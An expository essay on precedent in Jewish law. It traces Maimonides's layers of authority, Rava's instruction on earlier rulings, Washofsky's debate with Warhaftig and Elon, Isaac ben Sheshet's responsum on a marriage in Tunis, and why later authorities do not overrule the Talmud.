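# The binding force of precedent in Jewish law and the rule that later authorities prevail

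## How Jewish law is made and who its authorities are

Jewish law, or halakhah in Hebrew, is the body of rules that observant Jews regard as binding on them. It covers prayer, food and the Sabbath, as well as matters that modern states also regulate, such as marriage, inheritance, sale, debt and injury. For most of their history, Jewish communities ran their own courts to apply it. The rules rest on the Torah, the five books of Moses, and on the rabbis' interpretation of it. The central rabbinic work is the Babylonian Talmud, a record of legal debate that rabbis in Babylonia completed in about the sixth century.

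A judge in Jewish law, or a decisor (posek, a scholar whose rulings are law for the people who consult him), often faces a question that someone has already ruled on. Where there is a supreme court, its ruling stands until the court changes it. Jewish law has had no such court for about sixteen centuries, so its scholars have had to work out by other means when a past ruling binds, when a judge may depart from it, and whose view prevails when an early authority and a later one disagree.

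### The layers of the law

Maimonides, the twelfth-century jurist and philosopher, arranged the whole of Jewish law by subject in a code, the *Mishneh Torah*. In its section on the authority of the high court, *The Laws of the Rebellious Ones*, he sorts rules by their origin. The sages received some rules by word of mouth in a line going back to Moses, derived others from the text of the Torah by accepted methods of interpretation, and instituted the rest on their own authority as decrees, positive enactments and customs. A Jew must obey the high court on all of these. Maimonides claims that nobody ever disputed the received tradition, and that a dispute over a point therefore proves the point does not come from Moses.

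Jurists also use a simpler division between Torah law (de-oraita) and rabbinic law (de-rabbanan), which matters most in cases of doubt. The encyclopedia article *Mishpat Ivri* explains that a judge who is unsure takes the strict view in a matter of Torah law and the lenient view in a rabbinic one. A rule's category does not depend on its age, since a rabbinic rule may come from a very old enactment, while a newer rule can count as Torah law because a scholar found it in a verse.

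Rules that the sages derived by interpretation are hard to classify. Maimonides counted such a rule as Torah law only if it agreed with a tradition from Sinai and the Talmud classed it as Torah law. Nahmanides, writing in Spain in the next century, treated these rules as Torah law unless the Talmud marked them as rabbinic. Most later scholars sided with him. Scholars still dispute what Maimonides meant. Herman's *What Is the Subject of Principle 2* describes modern scholars who read him as holding that the rabbis created most of the law in their literature, and cites against them a letter in which Maimonides uses the term de-oraita (Torah law) for a law found only in the Talmud.

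Who may change a rule depends on the layer of law it belongs to. In the next chapter of the code (Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Rebels*), Maimonides gives no court the power to alter the received tradition permanently. If a rule was derived by interpretation, a later high court may overturn it if it finds a reason to read the Torah differently, because Deuteronomy sends the litigant to "the judge who will be in that age". A decree that has spread among the whole people is harder to undo, because only a court greater than the first "in wisdom and in number" may annul it, even if the reason for it has lapsed. (Every high court had seventy-one members, so Maimonides takes "number" to mean the sages of the generation who accepted the decision.) No later court may annul a decree that the sages meant as a safeguard around Torah law and that all Israel accepted. In an emergency, any court may suspend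 any rule, including one from the Torah, but it may not declare the suspension to be law for later generations.

A rule that judges derived from the Torah is easier to overturn than one they enacted themselves, which a newcomer would not expect. The likely reason is that an interpretation is a claim about what a text means, which can be mistaken, whereas a decree is legislation. A later court that thinks a decree unwise has not shown that it was never law.

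Maimonides holds that judges may make the law stricter as long as they are honest about whether a new rule comes from the Torah or from their own decree. His example is the ban on mixing meat and milk. The verse forbids cooking a kid in its mother's milk. By tradition, he writes, this bans both cooking and eating the meat of tame or wild animals in milk, but it does not cover fowl. A court that permitted venison in milk would be taking away from the Torah, and a court that banned chicken in milk and told people that the verse bans it would be adding to the Torah. Deuteronomy forbids both. But a court may ban chicken in milk by decree if it says openly that the Torah permits it. The judges' fear is that people who eat chicken in milk because the verse does not name it will reason the same way about venison, then beef, then goat in cow's milk.

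The example has troubled commentators on Maimonides, because elsewhere in the code he rules that the Torah does not ban wild meat in milk. Some of them take the example as hypothetical. His sharpest critic, Abraham ben David of Provence, rejected the principle behind it and held that a safeguard never counts as adding to the Torah, whatever its makers call it.

Maimonides lists custom (minhag) among the things a court establishes, but most customs grew up in communities without any court establishing them. Their force varies with the subject. According to *Mishpat Ivri*, the maxim that custom overrides the law holds only in civil matters, where the parties are already largely free to agree on terms other than the Torah's, a freedom they don't have in ritual matters.

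### The high court and what ended with it

The court Maimonides means is the Sanhedrin, which sat in the Chamber of Hewn Stone in the Jerusalem Temple. In his account, a man with a question first went to the court of his town. If the judges there did not know the answer, he and they (or their messengers) went up to Jerusalem and asked the court on the Temple Mount, then the court at the entrance to the Temple courtyard, and finally the Sanhedrin. If its members knew the answer, they gave it at once. Otherwise they argued until they agreed or took a vote, and the majority settled the law for everybody. He writes that no dispute in Israel lasted long while the court sat.

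That picture is idealized and dates from more than a thousand years after the Temple fell. The schools of Hillel and Shammai already disagreed on many points while the Temple stood. The route through the three Jerusalem courts, though, comes from the Mishnah, the collection of rabbinic law that Judah ha-Nasi compiled in about 200 CE. Under the Mishnah, a sage who ruled against the Sanhedrin's decision was a "rebellious elder" and faced death by strangulation. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Sanhedrin* stresses that the Mishnah defines this offence narrowly, so that a scholar had considerable freedom to disagree with the high court as long as he did not disobey it.

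Rome destroyed the Temple in 70 CE, and the bodies in Galilee that carried on some of the Sanhedrin's work had gradually disappeared by the early fifth century. Maimonides writes that disputes multiplied after that, with sages disagreeing about whether a thing was forbidden or permitted and each giving his own reason.

One obstacle to a new court is ordination. An essay from Yeshivat Har Etzion, a Talmudic academy in Israel, explains that a full member of the Sanhedrin must be ordained by a teacher who was himself ordained, in an unbroken chain back to Moses. That chain broke, and although Maimonides suggested how scholars might restart it, no attempt has won general acceptance. The other obstacle was distance. In the introduction to his code, Maimonides writes that the courts after the Talmud legislated for one country or several, and that the scattered Jewish communities never all adopted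 these courts' measures. No such court could compel the people of another country or require another court to adopt its decrees.

For some centuries, most Jewish communities treated the answers of the Babylonian academies as final. That ended in the eleventh century, when the centers in Spain and North Africa came to rely on their own scholars. Since then, a decisor's ruling has bound those who asked him the question, and perhaps his own community. It gains wider authority only if other scholars and communities choose to accept it.

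Maimonides also says that when two sages or two courts disagree and no Sanhedrin can settle the matter, an ordinary person who cannot tell which way the law leans should follow the stricter view on Torah law and the more lenient view on rabbinic law. Maimonides applies this rule whether the two lived in the same age or in different ages.

### The periods and the books

Jewish tradition groups its authorities by period. The boundaries are approximate, and historians move them by some decades.

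| Authorities | Dates | What they left |
|---|---|---|
| Tannaim | to about 200 CE | the Mishnah and other early collections |
| Amoraim | about 200 to 500 | the debates in the Jerusalem and Babylonian Talmuds |
| Savoraim | about 500 to 600 or 650 | the final editing of the Babylonian Talmud |
| Geonim | 7th to 11th century | answers sent from the Babylonian academies to Jews abroad |
| Rishonim ("early ones") | 11th to 15th century | the classic commentaries, and codes such as that of Maimonides |
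| Aharonim ("later ones") | 16th century onward | the *Shulhan Arukh* and the literature around it |

The most important break for the law came after the Talmud. The Torah remained the constitution, in the terms of *Mishpat Ivri*, but from then on judges based their decisions on the Talmud. The line between rishonim and aharonim is less sharp. It falls within the lifetimes of Joseph Karo, whose *Shulhan Arukh* of 1565 became the standard code, and Moses Isserles, whose glosses added the practice of the Ashkenazi Jews of central and eastern Europe. The article places both men at the end of the earlier period and the start of the later one.

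Commentaries and codes are two of the three main forms of post-Talmudic writing. Commentaries explain the Talmud line by line, as Rashi did in eleventh-century France, or compare and reconcile its passages, as his successors the tosafists did. Codes state the law by subject without the debate. Maimonides left the arguments and most of the names out of his code, and he hoped that nobody who had it would need another book on the law. That hope failed, and scholars have argued with his rulings ever since.

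A responsum is a decisor's written, reasoned answer to a question, often from a judge with a case too hard for him. *Mishpat Ivri* estimates that about 300,000 such decisions exist and calls them the case law of the system. For example, of some 1,050 responsa by Asher ben Yehiel, who moved from Germany to Spain around 1300, about 200 concern ritual, some 170 deal with family law, and more than 600 deal with property, debt, crime and the government of the community. These were actual disputes in which the losing side had money or standing at stake. Most questions came to be about ritual and the family only after the eighteenth century, when European states abolished the Jewish courts' jurisdiction.

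### Precedent, and four questions about it

In *Taking Precedent Seriously*, Mark Washofsky defines precedent as the practice of deciding disputed questions on the basis of earlier decisions. He adds that every legal system gives such decisions some weight, and the issue is how much. A judge must follow a binding precedent even if he thinks it is wrong, whereas he must consider a persuasive precedent but may reject it.

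Most academic scholars of Jewish law hold that its precedents are only persuasive, not binding. Washofsky quotes Zerach Warhaftig, who wrote a major work on the subject, as saying that a judge must study the precedents and take advice, but that the decision is his alone. One piece of evidence is that the traditional sources have words for a judicial decision but none for a precedent, so modern Hebrew had to coin one, *takdim*. Another is that Talmudic law, as Washofsky notes, does not generally require judges to give reasons. Without reasons, a later judge can hardly tell whether his own case is similar, and an appeal court has nothing to review. Both reflect a theory that the law is found in the Torah and the Talmud and that a ruling only applies it. On this theory, a ruling is good evidence of the law, but a judge with better evidence may set it aside.

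Washofsky thinks this describes the theory far better than the practice. Decisors defer to their predecessors so often, he argues, that a picture of judges free to rule as they see fit "does not begin to describe" the law as Jews live it. Even when they depart from a precedent, they tend to leave it standing. His example is a responsum by Isaac ben Sheshet, a fourteenth-century Spanish authority, about a childless man who wished to marry a woman unable to conceive. The Talmud and the codes were against the match. As Washofsky reads the responsum, Isaac presented the facts so that the case no longer seemed to be about procreation and the precedents no longer governed it, without questioning the rule or denying that it covered the man's situation. A judge who thought past rulings were mere advice would not have needed to do this. Still, the example shows that judges habitually defer to precedent,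 not that they have a duty to, so it does not contradict Warhaftig's statement, which is about the duty.

Much of the confusion on this subject comes from treating four questions as one. Suppose a town's rabbinic court orders Reuben to pay Simeon for a deposit that thieves stole from Reuben's house.

- Must Reuben pay? He must. The ruling binds the parties, and the medieval courts had the means to enforce it: fines, seizure of property, and the ban (herem), which cut a man off from the life of the community.
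- Must a judge in the next town, with the same facts before him, rule the same way? On the usual view he need not, though he ought to find out what the first court did.
- Must a judge two hundred years later do so? Here the medieval authorities disagreed, because the earlier judge might be one of the great names of the past.
- May the first court take its order back when it discovers a mistake? That depends on what kind of mistake it was.

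Whether a ruling binds the parties, a judge in the next town, or a judge two centuries later are separate questions. When scholars say that Jewish law has no binding precedent, they mean that a ruling does not bind the judge in the next town, and sometimes also that it does not bind the later judge. The ruling still binds the parties, so Reuben has to pay.

Abraham ben David wrote that no one in his day was allowed to dispute a ruling of the geonim on the basis of his own opinion, unless the matter was already a well-known controversy. Asher ben Yehiel, as Washofsky recounts, later distinguished between judges who do not know of an earlier decision and judges who disagree with it. If a judge rules without knowing of an earlier decision, and would have ruled otherwise had he known, his ruling is void, even if the earlier decision was made by a contemporary. But a judge who knows the earlier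 decision and finds it unconvincing may depart from it if he can support his view with proofs that persuade his colleagues, unless the Talmud clearly supports the earlier decision.

Asher defended the judge's freedom with the Talmudic maxim that Jephthah in his generation is like Samuel in his. The sages who coined it knew that Jephthah, a rough war leader in the Book of Judges, was no match for the prophet Samuel. They meant that people must go to the judge they have. Asher also shared the common belief in the decline of the generations. Washofsky notes that in the same discussion he grants that earlier sages usually stand higher in our eyes.

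Allowing later scholars to dissent is consistent with the belief that earlier scholars were greater, since a lesser scholar may still see something that a greater one missed. But many authorities went further and ruled that where earlier and later scholars disagree, the law follows the later ones (hilkheta ke-batrai). It is hard to see why a judge who has no proof of his own should prefer the later scholars if the earlier ones were greater.

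## Must a judge follow earlier rulings? Rava's instruction to his students

In the fourth century Rava, a leading sage in Babylonia, told two of his students, Rav Papa and Rav Huna son of Rav Joshua, what to do if they doubted one of his rulings. They would sit as judges themselves, and a litigant might bring them a document in which Rava had decided the litigant's case. Rava's instruction, in the tractate Bava Batra (130b–131a), became the main Talmudic source on whether a judge must follow an earlier decision.

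Rava told his students not to tear up such a document during his lifetime before coming to see him. If he had a good reason for the decision, he would tell them, and if he had none, he would withdraw it. After his death they should still not tear it up, he said, because he might have had an answer for them had he been there. But they should also not "infer any law from it", in the Soncino translation that My Jewish Learning prints, because a judge has only what his eyes see.

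While Rava is alive, he asks only that his students bring him their objections before they reject a ruling of his. If he cannot defend the ruling, it no longer stands, even though he is their teacher. After his death, the students cannot know whether he could have answered their objection, so a man who won his case before Rava keeps what Rava awarded him. But the students do not have to follow that decision in later cases if it looks wrong to them.

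It is less clear whether Rava meant all of his rulings or only those his students doubted. The Sefaria translation, which Greene (2024) quotes, adds in explanation that the students must not rule in accordance with the decision and that one must rule by one's own understanding. This seems to cover all of his rulings. Yet Rava's reason for not tearing up the document, that he might have had an answer, makes sense only if the students have an objection. On this narrower reading, they may still learn from his rulings when they find them sound. Precedent still does not bind them, because Rava releases them from the rulings they think are wrong.

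The maxim about the judge's eyes also appears in tractate Sanhedrin, where the sages use it to reassure a judge who is afraid to judge in case he makes a mistake. They tell him that he is responsible only for what is in front of him. Rava instead applies the maxim to the judge's view of the law.

### Why a decided case is a poor teacher

The discussion on that page of the Talmud starts with whether a man may leave his whole estate to one of his sons. In the translation in Hadran's *Bava Batra 130*, Rava rules that he may. The sages then disagree over whether a teacher's statement or his decision in an actual case is better evidence of the law.

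Rashbam (Samuel ben Meir, a grandson of Rashi who wrote in twelfth-century France) sees reasons both for and against learning the law from a teacher's actions, according to the Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Batra 130a-b* (2017). A teacher who acts on his view shows that he is sure of it, but a student watching him cannot know every fact that made the case special. Ritva, a later Spanish commentator, adds that the teacher may have had a particular reason to take a one-time measure.

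The Talmud then cites a rule that a student should not take the law from a theoretical statement or a decided case unless his teacher tells him that it is law to act on. Rashbam, as Washofsky quotes him, explains that "one may mistake the reason upon which that particular ruling is based", and that people often do. This was a real risk because judges generally did not have to give reasons.

Rashbam's point helps explain why even a great teacher's ruling is a doubtful guide after his death. A student may infer from a bare verdict a rule that the teacher never held, and he can no longer ask. This concern shrinks when judges write down their reasons, as in responsa. But Rava's own reason, that a judge has only his own eyes to judge with, applies even then, because a judge may understand his predecessor's argument perfectly and still find it wrong.

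### Later decisors on ruling by one's own understanding

Maimonides applied the same idea to everything written after the Talmud. In the introduction to his code, he writes that a later court need not follow a gaon's explanation of the law if its own is different. "Whichever [position] appears to be correct" prevails, whether it is the earlier or the later (translation by Judaism Reclaimed, 2024). Washofsky points out that Maimonides speaks here of geonim in the land of Israel, Babylonia, Spain and France. Maimonides was using the title for post-Talmudic scholars in general, and so denied the Babylonian academies any special rank among them.

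In practice Maimonides departed from his predecessors much less than this would allow. He wrote that he disagreed with Isaac Alfasi, the eleventh-century North African codifier, in no more than ten places. Abraham ben David departed from his predecessors more than his statement against disputing the geonim would allow. Washofsky describes his career as one long departure from the geonim's reading of the Talmud. Abraham made the statement in an attack on Zerahiah ha-Levi, a rival in Provence, and Washofsky suspects that he was simply using any argument he could find against Zerahiah.

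Asher ben Yehiel, who let a judge dissent if he had convincing proofs, also required proof when a judge chose between two great scholars who disagreed. He calls it a false judgment if the judge follows whichever scholar he likes. In the passage Washofsky translates, Asher tells a judge who has no clear proof for either side to leave the disputed property with the person who holds it. Asher also criticized judges in Spain who took their rulings straight from Maimonides's code. He warned that a man who did not compare a ruling there with its source in the Talmud was likely to misunderstand or misapply it.

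One text in the collection that Ziring (2021) translated for his students in *The Halakhic Process* goes further and calls a judge who decides only by what is written and explicit "weak and soft", adding that such a judge nullifies the maxim about the judge's eyes. Its author wants judges to compare the matter before them with the written cases that resemble it and draw out the principles. On this account, earlier cases should train a judge's discretion so that he can decide a case that none of them covers.

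Joseph ibn Migash, who led the academy at Lucena in Spain in the early twelfth century, thought that most judges could not be trusted with such discretion. His responsum 114 concerns whether a man who had never studied Talmud properly under a teacher, but had read many responsa of the geonim, could rule on questions of law. Ibn Migash answered that this man was fitter to rule than many who ruled from their own reading of the Talmud. Nobody in his time, he wrote, knew the Talmud well enough to decide from it without regard to the geonim. The man who followed their responsa might not understand the reasoning, but he was relying on a great and expert court. Ibn Migash wanted to stop those who relied on their own judgment.

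Moses Feinstein, the most influential Orthodox decisor in twentieth-century America, faced the same worry but reached the opposite conclusion. In the introduction to *Iggerot Moshe*, his collected responsa, he asks how scholars of his day can dare to rule when they may miss the truth. He distinguishes the truth as Heaven knows it from the truth for practice. A scholar who has studied the Talmud and the decisors as well as he can, seriously and in fear of God, must rule as the law then appears to him. His ruling is the truth for practice even if Heaven knows that the text means something else.

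Feinstein's proof comes from a Talmudic story. Rabbi Eliezer let people cut wood, make charcoal and forge a knife on the Sabbath if they needed the knife for a circumcision that day. The other sages forbade it, and the law follows them. Yet one town kept to Rabbi Eliezer's view, and the Talmud relates that its people were spared early death and a Roman decree against circumcision. Feinstein reasons that they would hardly have been rewarded if they had been sinning.

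The two men disagree mostly about who is competent. Ibn Migash says that no living scholar has fully mastered the Talmud, not that a geonic ruling would bind one who had. Feinstein lowers the standard to honest and thorough work, including the study of earlier decisors, which a living person can do. Anyone who believes in the decline of the generations will find his argument hard to reject, because a standard that nobody can meet would leave no one to answer questions. Ibn Migash can reply that a judge without full mastery can copy the geonim. But copying also takes judgment, because the judge has to decide which responsum fits his case, and a man who cannot follow the reasons is the most likely to make the mistake that Rashbam described.

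Other decisors took positions between these. Mosaic's *The Art of Halakhah* (2013) presents Elijah of Vilna, the eighteenth-century scholar known as the Vilna Gaon, as the model of those who decided strictly on the evidence, subject only to the Talmud. Others built on the *Shulhan Arukh* as if it were a statute. According to a scholar quoted in the article, Hayyim Soloveitchik of Brisk (1853–1918) advised deciding by the evidence but always arriving at the *Shulhan Arukh*'s conclusion.

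### The modern dispute over binding precedent

Scholars who deny that Jewish law has binding precedent build on Rava's maxim. Joel Roth, a Conservative scholar of Jewish law, calls the judge's duty to rule on his own understanding the "systemic principle" of the whole process. Eliav Shochetman, as quoted by Washofsky, cites the maxim to explain why one rabbinical court's decision on one set of facts does not bind another court. He regards responsa as expressions of legal opinion which, like other sources of that kind, carry weight according to the writer's reputation.

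A doctrine of binding precedent requires later judges to follow the rule behind an earlier decision. Menachem Elon, a justice of Israel's Supreme Court and a leading historian of Jewish law, argues that Jewish law can hardly give one case that power, since it has never accepted even a code that presents a single, unqualified opinion as the law.

Elon's premise is too strong. Maimonides wrote just such a code, and Joseph Karo recorded that his entire region followed it except where Maimonides's words were hard to understand or reconcile. Washofsky notes that Karo made this remark directly after citing Asher on the judge's freedom to disagree with the great decisors. Karo was telling readers that this freedom did not hold where he lived. Elon is right if he means that no such code was ever accepted by all Jews, but that would have given a judge in sixteenth-century Safed little freedom to depart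 from Maimonides.

Washofsky cites Maimonides's code as one of three kinds of evidence that precedent constrains a judge more than the theory allows. Some communities adopted an authority by formal enactment and others by custom. Several Sephardic communities chose Asher ben Yehiel, who had opposed deciding the law in that way. Karo, too, gives a reason for deference that applies to any scholar. He wrote that the medieval commentators had already produced good proofs for every side of every dispute, and asked who, in Washofsky's translation, is "arrogant enough" to think he can decide among those giants.

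This evidence shows that judges in many places were not free to decide for themselves, but it does not quite show that earlier rulings were binding simply because they were rulings. A judge in Cairo followed Maimonides' code because his community had chosen it, much as a judge elsewhere follows a statute. Warhaftig and Elon can accept that without giving up their view of decided cases.

Washofsky's evidence from judicial error is more relevant. The Talmud leaves some disputes between sages unresolved, though most courts may in practice follow one side. A judge who rules for the other side has made an error in weighing opinions. His ruling stands, but he must compensate the losing party. Washofsky argues that litigants may reasonably expect a judge to decide as most judges do, and that the law holds him to this expectation. Since a judge is liable for departing from the common practice, that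 practice seems to be more than advice.

Yet Maimonides describes this judge as one who *does not know* that the general practice goes the other way. The rule therefore leaves room for a judge who knows the practice and rejects it for good reasons, which Asher expressly permits. Washofsky grants this, but he observes that few judges can offer the kind of proofs Asher demands. The rest must apply established practice as law. To this extent the two sides are describing different judges, since Roth's principle fits the exceptional scholar and Washofsky's account fits the ordinary judge.

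Washofsky's remaining evidence is the force of consensus, which he says constrains even the exceptional scholar. His examples are modern. On abortion, the legal literature supports both a lenient approach, which allows it for a range of reasons including the mother's physical and emotional health, and a strict one, which allows it only to save her life. Respected Orthodox decisors have held each view, but Washofsky finds little sign in Orthodox medical ethics handbooks for general readers that the lenient view is still available.

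Divorce is a sharper example, because under Jewish law only the husband can give one, and a wife whose husband refuses cannot remarry. Rashi and Maimonides read the Talmud as allowing a court to force a husband to divorce a wife who says she finds him repulsive. Rabbenu Tam, another grandson of Rashi, rejected this reading, and nearly all later medieval authorities agreed with him, including Nahmanides and Asher ben Yehiel. Washofsky adds, in an essay in *Progressive halakhah*, that the *Shulhan Arukh* does not mention Rashi and Maimonides' view.

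The modern Orthodox rabbi Shlomo Riskin proposed to restore it. He argued that Rashi and Maimonides had read the Talmud at least as well as Rabbenu Tam, and that the need to free deserted wives now outweighed the concern for the stability of marriage that had apparently motivated Rabbenu Tam. According to Washofsky, Riskin's Orthodox critics rejected the proposal because Rabbenu Tam's view had become part of the *Shulhan Arukh*, and told him to look for a remedy that others might accept.

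Washofsky acknowledges the objection that consensus is only a social fact. On this view, communities tend to settle on an answer and treat anyone who reopens the question as a troublemaker, but a competent scholar remains free in theory to reopen it. Washofsky replies that practice decides what the law is for the people who live by it, so a freedom that nobody can use matters little. He adds that some authorities do give consensus a basis in theory. Joseph Dov Soloveitchik distinguished a tradition of learning, made up of arguments and proofs, from a tradition of practice, which the community forms by the way it keeps the law and which proofs cannot overturn.

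The first answer does not meet the objection, because Elon and Warhaftig never denied that rabbis defer. Washofsky could have drawn stronger support from Riskin's critics. They argued that because the law was settled, Riskin should not rule differently, whatever the merits of his reading. They were therefore treating deference as a duty, rather than just deferring themselves.

Divorce may be a special case, though. If a court forces a husband to divorce his wife without legal grounds, the divorce is void, and her children by a second husband are barred from marrying most other Jews. Judges therefore have strong reasons for caution even if they think precedent has no authority of its own. Washofsky also has an interest in the outcome. He is a liberal scholar writing for other liberals, and he wants them to stop citing the judge's freedom to justify change. His warning about method holds regardless.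 He argues that general sayings such as Rava's are weak evidence of how a legal system works, and that the way to find out is to study how a decisor deals with a precedent that conflicts with the ruling he wants to make.

### Isaac ben Sheshet and the marriage in Tunis

For this purpose he chose the responsum on the childless man's marriage, which Isaac ben Sheshet (Rivash, 1326–1408) wrote for the Jewish community of Tunis. The man, Shmuel Aramah, wanted to marry a ninety-year-old woman with a fortune of eighty gold doubloons. The community's leaders forbade the match, saying that he was after her money and that a man must father children before he may marry a woman who cannot have any. Aramah complained to the city's Muslim ruler that the Jews were keeping him from marrying. Both sides agreed to put the question to Isaac.

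Isaac begins by presenting the leaders' case. The Mishnah, the Talmud and Maimonides all oppose the marriage, and the law even requires a court to force a man to divorce a wife who has lived with him for ten years without bearing a child. Isaac writes that this rule, which concerns a woman who might still conceive, applies with greater force to one who is too old to do so. He cites no dissenting opinion. Washofsky thinks this opening helps Isaac, because readers who have seen him set out the contrary law in full will trust him when he departs from it.

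"Yet what can I do?" he then asks, in Washofsky's translation. He has never seen or heard of a court in his time forcing such a divorce. Nor do courts step in when a man marries a girl too young to bear children, or when a scholar's daughter marries an ignorant man, although the Talmud disapproves of both. If courts enforced all the rules about suitable matches, he explains, they would have to break up many marriages. Most of the wives would be owed the sum promised in their marriage contracts, and every one of those contracts would lead to a quarrel over money. So for generations the sages have left these couples alone, unless the union is incestuous or breaks the special rules for priests, or the couple bring a dispute to court themselves.

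So far he has defended the courts by giving a sensible reason to live with the conflict between law and practice, but he has not said that the marriage is lawful.

Isaac finally turns to the woman, whom nobody had yet considered. He borrows a phrase from a case in the Talmud (Yevamot 65b), in which a woman asked Rav Nahman for a divorce because her husband could not give her children. Rav Nahman told her that she had no claim, because the commandment to have children does not apply to women. She answered that she needed a staff for her hand and a hoe for her burial, meaning a child to support her in old age and bury her when she died, and he granted the divorce. Isaac applies her words to the old woman of Tunis, who wants a husband "in place of a son" to be her staff and her hoe. He also presents Aramah, whom the leaders had called greedy, as driven to the match by hardship. He tells the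 leaders that many great communities, full of scholars, have overlooked such marriages, and that they may do so too if they wish.

Washofsky reads this as new law that approves of the marriage. On his reading, Rav Nahman had recognized a woman's need for children as grounds for divorce, and Isaac extends that need to a husband. But Isaac tells the leaders only that they may look away, which would be a strange thing to say if the law approved of the marriage. He may have cited the woman's plea to make looking away seem kind, not to create a right. Washofsky himself calls the new interpretation a hint when he introduces it.

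Under either reading, the responsum fits neither of the usual theories well. If court practice made law, Isaac could have said the courts had changed the rule, but he says they depart from it. He also treats past rulings as more than advice, since he leaves every contrary authority in place and finds a reason not to act on it. Washofsky admits that one responsum cannot show how decisors generally behave, and that a proper study would fill many volumes.

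Isaac explained his reasons at length in his responsum, but later codifiers drew opposite rules from it. Karo cited its opening as proof that a court forces a man to divorce a wife who is past childbearing, and he never mentioned what followed. Isserles relied on the later part and ruled that "nowadays the custom is not to coerce", as Washofsky translates him.

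## Why no later court overrules the Talmud

Joseph Karo points out in the *Kesef Mishneh*, his commentary on Maimonides's code, that Maimonides seems to give later courts a freedom that the sages of the Talmud never used.

Maimonides rules that a later high court may overturn an earlier one's interpretation of the Torah. In the translation on Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Rebels 2*, the later court may "revoke it and rule according to their perception". He requires a later court to be greater than the earlier one if it is to overturn a decree. He sets no such requirement for interpretations, which implies that even a lesser court may overturn them.

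Karo asks why, if Maimonides's rule is correct, the amoraim do not dispute the tannaim. Throughout the Talmud, when an amora states a law, a colleague may object that it contradicts the Mishnah or another teaching of the tannaim. The amora must then show that another tanna agreed with him, or his view fails. Under Maimonides's rule, he could have replied that he reads the Torah differently.

Karo offers a tentative answer in the Hebrew text that Ziring reprints in *Who has the Final Say on Biblical or Rabbinic Law?* Karo writes that "it is possible to say" that from the day the Mishnah closed, the later generations "upheld and accepted" that they would not dispute the earlier ones. He adds that they did the same when the Talmud closed, and that nobody has had permission to dispute it since.

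The words "upheld and accepted" come from the Book of Esther, where the Jews of Persia take on the festival of Purim for themselves and their descendants. Rava, in the Talmud (Shabbat 88a), reads the verse as saying that they also accepted the Torah again, this time freely. The same passage says that God had held the mountain over the Israelites' heads at Sinai, so they could plead duress. Karo's choice of words suggests that the Talmud binds later Jews in much the way the Torah does, because an earlier generation accepted it on their behalf.

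He does not say who accepted the rule or where, and no surviving source records such a decision. The closest is a line in the Talmud (Bava Metzia 86a) that calls Judah ha-Nasi and Rabbi Nathan the end of the Mishnah, and Rav Ashi and Ravina, who taught in Babylonia around the fifth century, the end of *hora'ah*, or instruction. Phillips (2025), in *Talmud Reclaimed and a Battle Over Methodologies of the Rishonim*, translates the second phrase as "the conclusion of [authoritative] legal rulings" and admits that it is hard to put into plain English. The line does not mention anyone agreeing to be bound.

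The tannaitic and amoraic periods did not end sharply, either. Rav, who founded an academy in Babylonia in the third century, belonged to the generation between the tannaim and the amoraim. When a tannaitic text contradicts him, the Talmud sometimes answers that Rav counts as a tanna and may dispute it. The savoraim went on editing the Talmud for a century or so after Rav Ashi and Ravina. Karo's best evidence, the way the amoraim argue, proves that they followed the rule, but not that anyone had adopted it on a particular day.

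A simpler answer to his question is that Maimonides's rule is about high courts, and the amoraim in Babylonia did not have one, so they could not overturn what the tannaim had decided. But this would not protect the Talmud itself from being overruled. Because its Babylonian sages were not a Sanhedrin, a medieval scholar would have owed them no more deference than he owed any other learned men of the past.

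### Maimonides on what all Israel accepted

Maimonides gives his reason in the introduction to his code. He writes that everything in the Babylonian Talmud is "incumbent on the entire Jewish people to follow" (translation printed in Daat Torah's *Talmudic Authority*, 2024). He adds that every city and country must keep the customs, decrees and enactments of the Talmud's sages, and that others should compel those that do not, because all Israel accepted them.

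Maimonides explains that the geonim never gained the same authority because the Jews scattered to more distant lands after Rav Ashi's court compiled the Talmud. Wars made the roads dangerous, and students no longer came to the academies in their thousands. From then on, no court's rules reached all the Jews. Maimonides says that these later courts count only as individuals, since the Sanhedrin had ceased to exist many years before the Talmud was written. Rav Ashi's court was not a Sanhedrin either, but it differed from the later courts because Jews everywhere adopted its work.

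In the Hebrew text on Sefaria's *Starting in the middle*, Maimonides adds that the sages who legislated and judged in the Talmud were all or most of the sages of Israel, and that they had received the tradition in a line going back to Moses. Elchanan Wasserman, who headed a Talmudic academy in eastern Europe before the Second World War, made the first point the main ground for the Talmud's authority, arguing that a gathering of all or most of the sages has the authority of the high court.

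Wasserman's argument that the Babylonian sages spoke for most of Israel is weaker than the argument from acceptance. The sages in Palestine produced their own Talmud, which often reaches different conclusions, so his claim is doubtful. Even if it is true, Maimonides lets a later high court overturn an earlier one's interpretations. Wasserman can explain why an individual scholar may not dispute the Talmud, but not why a later gathering of equal standing could not.

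Under Maimonides's law of decrees, a decree lapses if most of the people do not accept it. In the introduction to his code, he extends this requirement of acceptance to interpretations of the Torah. Elsewhere in the code, an interpretation binds people as soon as the high court adopts it, whether or not they accept it, but only until a later court interprets the verse differently. The Talmud's interpretations became permanent once all Israel had accepted the Talmud.

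Maimonides made full use of his freedom to disagree with the geonim. In letters translated by Buchman (2009) in *Tradition! Tradition?*, he says he made most of the mistakes in the first version of his commentary on the Mishnah because he followed geonim. In his book on the 613 commandments, he complains that nearly everyone who tried to list them had copied *Halakhot Gedolot*, a ninth-century code, "as if minds were frozen by this man's work". But in his own code, he allows nobody to correct the law of the Talmud in this way.

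### When the Jews accepted the Talmud, and which of them did

Historians cannot say when this acceptance took place. *Book Historical Bavli Questions* (Landes, 2026) surveys the research. It reports that Heinrich Graetz, in the nineteenth century, thought the Jews of Babylonia had accepted the Talmud from the start, and that other Jews followed once the Islamic conquests had joined their lands to Babylonia and they began sending questions to the geonim. Some decades later, Salo Baron wrote that the geonim set out to bring all Jews under the Babylonian Talmud "through suasion or threats". In 1974 Jacob Neusner called the question unanswerable, noting that few sources survive from the sixth to the ninth centuries, when the change seems to have happened. Landes thinks historians now know a good deal more, but he still describes much of the process as unknown.

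The Jews of Palestine are the clearest case of late acceptance. A letter by Pirqoi ben Baboi, a Babylonian polemicist, describes how Yehudai, a Babylonian gaon of about two generations earlier, tried to persuade them in the middle of the eighth century that the Babylonian tradition was correct. They answered that custom overrides the law. They were therefore still resisting more than two centuries after Rav Ashi, but they eventually accepted the Babylonian Talmud. Later legal works from Palestine rely on it, as do responsa by the heads of the Palestinian academy. Landes warns that the evidence for the stages in between is partly circular, because scholars date some Palestinian works by their use of the Babylonian Talmud.

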